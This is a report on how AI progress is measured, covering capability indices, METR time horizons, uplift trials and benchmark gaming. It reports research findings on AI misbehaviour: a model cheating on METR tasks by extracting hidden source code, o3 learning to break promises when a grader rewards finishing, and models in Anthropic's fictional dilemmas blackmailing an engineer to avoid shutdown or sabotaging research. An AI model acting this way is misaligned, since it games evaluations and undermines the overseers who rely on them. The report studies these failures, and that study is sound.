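The link between A and C depends entirely on B. If B happened to be unusually good at the topics in the hard test and scored 50% instead of 27%, the test's estimated difficulty would be 120, and C's estimated ability would drop to 130 even though C had not changed. Using more models that take both tests reduces the effect of such accidents. It is also necessary for estimating the slopes, which were assumed in the example. If the slopes were unknown, there would be five unknown quantities after fixing the scale and only four scores to determine them.

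### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale on which Gringras and Salahshoor measured the publication gap, applies this method to a large table of public results. In their paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted those scores. They did not use release dates, so the steady rise in ability they found over time was not built into the method.

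The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would fit the data equally well. Doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes would also make no difference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* settles both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it gives every other model a position relative to these, with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixed their values. If new results showed that GPT-5 was better than people had thought, it would stay at 150 and other models would move.

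A ten-point rise corresponds to different gains on different benchmarks. The same page compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model that rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Small leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) mean little. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. One point is about a month of progress at the pace Gringras and Salahshoor measured. Epoch AI warns that it may revise the anchor values as it adds models and tests, so anyone quoting an ECI score should give the date.

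### What linking takes for granted

Giving each model one number assumes that a single ability explains its scores on every test. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false but find it useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

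The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking. More coding tests would favour Claude, and splitting one coding test into two would double its weight. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler version of the formula to a different collection of results, and its ranking of 74 models has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models differ widely in strength and are easy to put in order, so the correlation shows much less about whether either scale can rank two current frontier models.

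Linking also assumes that a test stays equally difficult. Revising a test violates that assumption, so the corrected FrontierMath should be listed in the table as a new benchmark, not as more results on the old one. Leaked answers also violate it, because they make the test easier only for later models.

New tests cause another problem because nearly every model fails them at first. If all the scores are close to zero, the data show that the test is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks what AI services cost for a given level of quality, reduces this problem by first fitting the scale to ten well-covered anchor benchmarks. It then holds the anchors fixed while it places the other benchmarks, so a new test with few results can't distort the comparison between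 older models. Errors in the anchors still affect everything else on the scale.

### How a better harness can pass for a better model

The last assumption is that everyone ran the tests in a comparable way. Epoch uses a consistent set-up for its own evaluations, but many of its scores come from outside sources that don't.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores that OpenAI's o3-mini received on FrontierMath in early 2025. OpenAI reported over 32%, while Epoch measured 11% with its own harness. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a gap this large would look like a gain of about six ECI points, or half a year of progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, given the model more computing time or tested it on a different subset of the problems. Because ECI combines many tests, one inflated score would raise a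 model's ECI by less than six points, but a developer that ran all its tests in a better harness would gain on each of them.

Testers still report different scores for newer models. noze contrasts OpenAI's score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the 63% found by the people who run that test. A gap that wide under one model name probably comes mostly from how each side tested the model.

Evaluators can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new harness by running the old model in the new harness. Suppose an old model scores 50% in the old harness and its successor scores 60% in a new one. If the old model scores 58% in the new harness, the successor is only two points better when both models use the same harness.

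METR made this kind of check when it moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both and compared the results task by task. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. On a revised set of tasks, three models got almost the same results in both. Changing the harness therefore had only a modest effect in this case, which METR could know only because it had tested the same models in both.

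### Measuring ability in human working time

An ECI score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a human expert needs for a task, and AISI does the same for its hacking tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model is usually several times faster than the expert.

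METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly programming, machine learning and security problems, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b describe the model. For example, if a model's fitted chance of success is 75% on one-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at four hours, which is two doublings from each. This is the item-response formula again, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

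On tasks about two hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

Some doublings of a model's time horizon also represent more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

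METR's scale also depends on its choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimates for models it had already tested changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. But because estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster even though no new model had been added.

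Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predicted METR's horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. This is some evidence that the two scales measure related things, but any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will tend to correlate.

### When models outgrow the longest tasks

To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ended (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). METR estimates the 50% point at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) but writes that she doesn't take the specific number literally.

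The human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks. In January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, and METR had estimated the others. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours made with that suite are unreliable.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

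| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the model did the task as asked, but it may underestimate what the model could do without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the ones METR most needs.

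Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, despite their cost. METR published an expanded measure on 20 November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that need judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

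Testing models on longer tasks won't produce a single time horizon that applies to all work, because models do much better on some kinds of task than on others. In April 2026, METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

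The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents and may choose differently as the agents improve. Delegating more monitoring would raise the rate even if the model stayed the same, while delegating harder work would cause the rate to understate the improvement. Repeating a fixed sample of the March tasks with the October agents would show how much of the change came from the models.

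## Trials with people while the AI changes

Test scores mostly show what an AI system can do by itself. To measure how much it helps people, researchers run uplift studies, experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. Some of these studies have found that AI makes people slower.

### What a randomised trial assumes

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets a treatment. With enough participants, the groups should be alike in everything else, such as skill and motivation, so the treatment is the likely cause of any clear difference in their results. This reasoning assumes that the treatment is one well-defined thing, that the comparison group's situation stays the same, and that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. An AI update can break all three assumptions, whereas drug trials usually come close to meeting them because a pill's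 ingredients don't change during the trial.

If a provider revises a model halfway through a trial, participants receive two treatments under one name. The trial then has poor intervention fidelity (the degree to which participants receive the treatment the study specified).

The comparison group's tools can change too. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with web search and 40 minutes with a chatbot. Then the search engine starts showing AI-written answers, which save the comparison group 15 minutes. The chatbot's measured benefit drops from 20 minutes to 5, although the chatbot is as good as before.

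Leakage occurs when people in the comparison group secretly use AI or pick up methods from those who have it. If a quarter of them secretly use the chatbot in this example, their average time falls to 55 minutes and the measured benefit is 15 minutes instead of 20. Suppose an update then makes the chatbot save 30 minutes, which tempts half the comparison group to use it. Their average falls to 45 minutes and the AI group's falls to 30, so the measured benefit is still 15 minutes even though the chatbot now saves 10 minutes more than before.

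### What practitioners reported

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had experience running uplift studies. The American research institute RAND led the project. The studies discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The most common subject was biology, including biological weapons risk.

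One interviewee, "Expert N", was working on a cybersecurity study. When the team began designing its experiment, public models could run code and install extra software tools. Later, the team saw "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier snapshot. Expert N warned that if a team didn't know about such an update during a three-month study, its results from before and after the update wouldn't be comparable.

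The refusals may have come from a new safety filter rather than a revised model, but participants would get less help either way. A study of whether AI helps attackers could then find little benefit and make the original model look safer than it was.

Paskov and colleagues sorted the practitioners' problems into nine groups and rated how specific each was to language models. Only intervention fidelity got the highest rating, which was for problems with little or no precedent in earlier trials. Comparison groups and leakage got the middle rating, because researchers have met these problems before but the usual remedies aren't good enough. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug, whereas almost anyone can open a chatbot.

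These ratings are the researchers' own judgments. The interviews show that updates have disrupted studies, but not how often. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, where staff would be more likely to know when a model had changed.

### An update that reaches everyone at once

Take a 12-week trial of AI against no AI, in which a task takes 60 minutes without AI. The old version of the AI saves 10 minutes and the new version saves 30. If everyone in the AI group gets the new version after week 6, the trial will find an average saving of

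(6 × 10 + 6 × 30) / 12 = 20 minutes

Neither version saves 20 minutes, but that figure is still an unbiased estimate of how much time access to the product saved on average over those 12 weeks. The update changed what the trial estimates, so the result depends on when the provider released the update. If it had come after week 9, the same trial with the same people would have found a saving of 15 minutes.

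Researchers who know the date of the update can analyse the two periods separately, which gives estimates of 10 and 30 minutes, but they lose precision. If the overall result has a standard error of 4 minutes, the difference between the periods has a standard error of about 8. They also can't be sure that the new version caused the whole difference, because participants may have become better at using AI in the meantime. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed with it after six months' practice.

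### An update that reaches some people first

Uneven updates can do more harm. Suppose a trial tests whether a training course helps people use an AI product, and both groups use the same product. A task takes 50 minutes with the old version and 30 with the new one, and the course saves 5 minutes with either. The researchers bought the trained group's accounts on a plan that happens to get updates sooner, so that group does 60% of its tasks with the new version, compared with 20% for the untrained group.

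| | Old version | New version | Share of tasks on new version | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 45 minutes | 25 minutes | 60% | 33 minutes |
| Untrained | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 20% | 46 minutes |

The course appears to save 13 minutes, but 8 of those come from the update. Adding participants wouldn't reduce this bias.

Paskov and colleagues seem too strict in treating any mixture of versions at the same time as a threat to validity, at least for a simple trial of AI against no AI. Chance still decided who got access, so the difference between the groups fairly measures the effect of whatever mixture people received. But researchers can't fairly compare participants who had an update with those who didn't. Suppose experienced users take 40 minutes with the old version and novices take 60, and the update saves everyone 10 minutes but reaches experienced users first. The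 comparison is then 30 minutes against 60, so the update seems to save 30 minutes instead of 10.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known uplift study of programmers has run into most of these problems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. Developers reported how long each task took and usually recorded their screens while they worked. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

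Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They estimated S with a regression that used the developers' forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each task. Across 246 tasks, S was 0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.39. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when the developer could use it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

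The design handled updates fairly well. METR randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked under both conditions. A new model would become available for all of a developer's remaining AI tasks at once. The result therefore describes the tools of February to June 2025, not one model. The comparison condition was less well controlled, because developers could still use search engines, some of which use AI in the background.

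To explain the slowdown, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and interviewed the developers. They considered 20 possible factors and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other nine. They warned that later models might well speed up the same developers on the same kind of work.

The evidence for a slowdown was also weaker than its fame suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. Judging by its confidence interval, METR's result has a p-value of about 0.03, which meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the stricter one.

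Repeating the trial with the same AI could also have given a different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* is a reanalysis that estimates what repeat trials might find if effects varied between them as much as they do in medicine and economics. The plausible results ranged from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. That range depends on an assumption borrowed from other fields, but it is a good reason not to attribute every difference between an old trial and a new one to better AI.

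### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these results alongside the earlier one:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
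|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% is roughly 2.3 standard errors, calculated from the published intervals, which is more than sampling error would usually produce. But the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the 10 who came back, so some of the change may reflect who returned.

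The main reason for METR's distrust is that AI had become so popular that developers avoided the comparison condition, which required working without it. A growing share didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the study lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

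Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 23%, but if the developer keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5%, even if the randomisation is perfect.

Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed between the conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation the developer wrote, so tasks that took the same time didn't always produce the same output.

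METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved and only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown. The missing people and tasks make the first conclusion reasonable, but the errors in reported time make it less certain, because they could make the estimates too high or too low.

Lower pay could also explain the missing developers and tasks, because METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it accepts that the pay cut probably contributed. Because pay and AI changed together, the results can't show how much each mattered. METR could find out by offering the old rate to randomly chosen developers and comparing how many in each group take part and which tasks they submit.

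An outside analyst tried to estimate the size of the problem from METR's published data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favoured large savings, and no analysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of the true effect, but it shows that missing data could plausibly hide a much larger effect than the 6% measured.

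### METR's later evidence

As of early December 2026, METR's list of research includes no newer trial of developers with and without AI. METR has tried other methods that all avoid the unpopular no-AI condition.

One method is to ask people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and made them three times as fast. METR doubts these figures, partly because the developers in its first trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimate, reported the smallest gains of any group.

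AI can greatly speed up a task without adding much value, which also causes a problem for trials. With AI, a researcher can quickly build an interactive data display that would otherwise have taken days, but the display may add little to the project, and without AI the researcher wouldn't have built it. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore separates the gain on the tasks people did before, the gain on the tasks they choose now, and the gain in the value of their work. As AI improves and people choose different tasks, these three gains can diverge, so two well-run trials a year apart may measure different things.

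METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also used records of people's work with AI to estimate time savings. For seven of METR's technical staff, it estimated savings of between 1.5 and 13 times, counting only tasks done with Claude Code, a programming agent. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the true benefit, since people tend to use AI where it helps most and may not have done those tasks at all without it.

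### What the remedies give up

Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee access to a fixed model snapshot for a whole study. This would have solved Expert N's problem if the guarantee also covered safety filters and tools. The drawback is that the results may be out of date by the time they are published. A snapshot also doesn't stop a comparison group from getting access to better AI elsewhere, or developers from refusing to work without AI.

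Short, intensive trials leave less time for anything to change. At OpenAI's recent pace, a two-day trial has roughly a 3% chance of coinciding with a main release, while a three-month trial is almost certain to. METR expects people to accept a few days without AI more readily than months, especially for higher pay. But a short trial can't show what happens as people learn to use a system, and it excludes projects that take weeks, where the newest AI agents may make the most difference.

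When everyone gets the same task, participants can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, and their results are easier to compare. But a shared task is less realistic. The developers in METR's first trial knew their own projects very well, and few people know an unfamiliar task that well. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for this lack of realism. Its participants were much faster with AI, but they were building a very basic web server, which resembles many examples in AI training data.

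Fixed tasks still need a comparison without AI, which gets more expensive as AI improves, because a task long enough to challenge a person using the latest AI may take weeks by hand. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating the time without AI once, then paying people to do the tasks with each new model. With 50 tasks that take about an hour each, this would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. The method is cheap because it omits the randomised comparison. The paper's example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code, which it estimates would have taken 80 hours without AI in 2022. If the real figure was 40, every later estimate of the benefit would be twice as large as it should be.

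Companies often release new products in stages, and researchers can use the people still waiting as a comparison group. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that this would add little burden, since companies often can't give a product to everybody at once. This approach also covers real users doing their own work. However, researchers need the company's cooperation, and the comparison group disappears when the release is complete. Paskov and colleagues list release by user tier as a suitable case, but paying customers who get a product first probably differ from free users in skill and motivation, which would create the same bias as the uneven update above. A company could avoid this by choosing the order at random within each tier.

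The last remedy is to keep the tasks, recruitment and scoring the same and randomly assign participants to different models, adding new models as they come out. METR tried this in a small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

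Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers avoided the earlier study. Counting only active human time also excludes the hours people spend waiting for an agent. But the pilot covered only one task, and Opus 4.6's results on Anthropic's code-speed test showed that AI is unusually good at that kind of task, so the gain on research in general may well be smaller. Claude Fable 5.2 was already out when METR published the result.

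This design compares AI models only with one another, so it doesn't directly measure how much AI helps compared with no AI. If a later trial found Fable 5.2 to be 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 on the same task, researchers could multiply the two trials' figures and estimate that it was 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. Errors build up along such a chain, and after four equally precise comparisons the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is twice that of a single one. Because people's skill with AI changes between trials, each trial also has to retest a model from the previous one with new participants, which is possible only while the provider still offers that model.

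## How publishing a test changes later models

Developers replace their models with or without testing, but a published test influences what the replacements are like. Its questions can end up in training data. Developers can choose whichever version scores best, train a model on similar tasks, or repair a fault that the test revealed. Even an article about the test may teach a later model what tests look like. Some of these changes improve the next model, but others only raise its score.

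### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists ran into this problem long before AI developers did. In 1970, Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. This suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. Partly for that reason, it dropped its direct limits on lending in 1971. Commercial banks then competed for deposits by paying better rates, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years.

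Goodhart wrote in a 1975 conference paper, later reprinted in a book as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this original version. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later.

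The Bank had been using a broad measure of money to guide its policy. The relationship for a narrower measure, which wasn't its main guide, stayed stable through the same years. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen. This suggests that relying on a measure helped make it fail, and that a turbulent economy wasn't the only cause. The same reasoning is the basic argument for withholding some AI tests from developers.

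The American psychologist Donald Campbell described a related law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a number to make decisions, he argued, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to questions on the final test.

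People generally agreed that this was scandalous, but they were still arguing about whether it would have been acceptable for the contractors to tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI developers face a similar problem. Training on leaked answers is plainly cheating, but training on similar tasks may be a reasonable way to teach a skill.

AI developers also have strong reasons to want high scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. But neither law predicts how large the distortion will be. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how a metric can improve a system at first and become useless or harmful only when people optimize for it too much.

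### When relying on a test changes its meaning

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts the problem in mathematical form. Its first example is a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's prediction rule changes the data, whereas ordinary machine learning looks for the rule with the lowest average error on data that the rule doesn't affect.

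Let θ be a rule and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it. The error that matters is then

PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ)

which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. A rule θ* is a stable point if no other rule would do better on the data that θ* produces:

average error of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ average error of θ on D(θ*), for every rule θ

People can look for a stable point by using a rule, collecting the data that result, fitting a new rule to them, and repeating.

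The idea carries over to benchmarks. Suppose companies use a coding benchmark to predict how useful a model will be at work, and let w be the gain in usefulness, in points, that they expect from each extra point on the benchmark. While nobody relies on the test, an extra point is really worth 0.9. The more buyers rely on it, the more developers train for it, so that

real value of a point = 0.9 − 0.5w

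If buyers re-estimate w every year from the latest models, this happens:

| Year | Value buyers expect (w) | Real value that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Eventually | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In year 2, buyers expect twice as much from a high score as they get. A year later they are too sceptical. Their estimates gradually settle at 0.6, which is stable because developers respond to that expectation in a way that makes a point worth 0.6. Buyers then value a point correctly, but it is worth a third less than before anyone relied on the test.

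The estimates settle only because developers respond mildly. If the 0.5 were 1.2, each year's error would be larger than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated refitting reaches a stable point if small changes in the rule cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the way error is measured meets some technical conditions. Without those conditions, refitting may never settle.

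Their theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, which isn't true of a published benchmark. If the buyers in the example lost interest and w went back to zero, a point wouldn't regain its value of 0.9, because the questions would still be in the training data.

### Questions in the training data

Researchers have leaked many tests by running them on commercial models. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers that had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Based on OpenAI's data policy, they estimated that the papers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in the models' first year. OpenAI could have used these samples to improve its models, but nobody outside the company knows how many it did use.

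Later work has looked for traces of published tests in the models themselves, and the results depend heavily on the method. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for text matching 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The search suggested that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. When they hid a word or an answer option and asked six models to fill it in, they found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. A text search misses paraphrases, while a model can sometimes fill in a missing word without having seen the question, so the true share may well lie between the two figures. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

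The most direct evidence that a model was trained on a published test is that it writes out a question and its answer when neither was in its input. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study of 20 benchmarks, reports that some base models do this. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant. Giving the models no credit for leaked questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. That correction is probably too harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions anyway. Leaks are still a problem for researchers who use an open-weight model as a fixed specimen, because anything they build on a contaminated base model may inherit the answers.

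A leak does the most harm when the test is also faulty. OpenAI found that models which had seen SWE-bench problems in training were more likely to pass checks that required details missing from the problem description, which other models would have had to guess. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak more often than hard ones, so most of the information left in an old test comes from its hard questions. That may be true of expert-written exams, but some of the hardest SWE-bench problems were hard because they were faulty, and a leak could help a model most on those.

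### Choosing and training for the score

A developer can raise its score without training on any of the test questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the test measures each with a standard error of 2 points. By luck alone, the best result will be about 3.7 points above their true level on average. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, cites an audit which found that providers had tried dozens of private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published the best.

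Training can affect a model more deeply than selection can. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer wants the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

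*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. The team then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish by breaking an explicit promise.

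| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests of coding style, the models' sensitivity to documents rose over the run mainly when the documents set the grader against another party. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This is evidence against the explanation that the later version was simply easier to influence with documents, whatever they said.

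These versions had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved differently. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks, and the experiment was about graders used in training, not public benchmarks. Still, a model that adjusts its answers to suit whoever is scoring it could do well on any test it treats as scored, including one its developer has never seen. Comparing its results on public and secret questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because both scores would be too high.

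### Repairing what a test found

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly. In the best-known one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it can blackmail him. Anthropic then wanted to remove the behaviour, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes what worked.

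The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept only responses in which the model behaved well. They also tried training on conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The table shows how often the copies misbehaved, averaged across three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

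| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally good on this test, but they differ on Anthropic's broader automated audit, which covered many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the copy trained on advice did better. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such scenarios risky because it weakens the test as a warning without making the model much safer in general.

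Anthropic used the direct approach in two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiments with copies of Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

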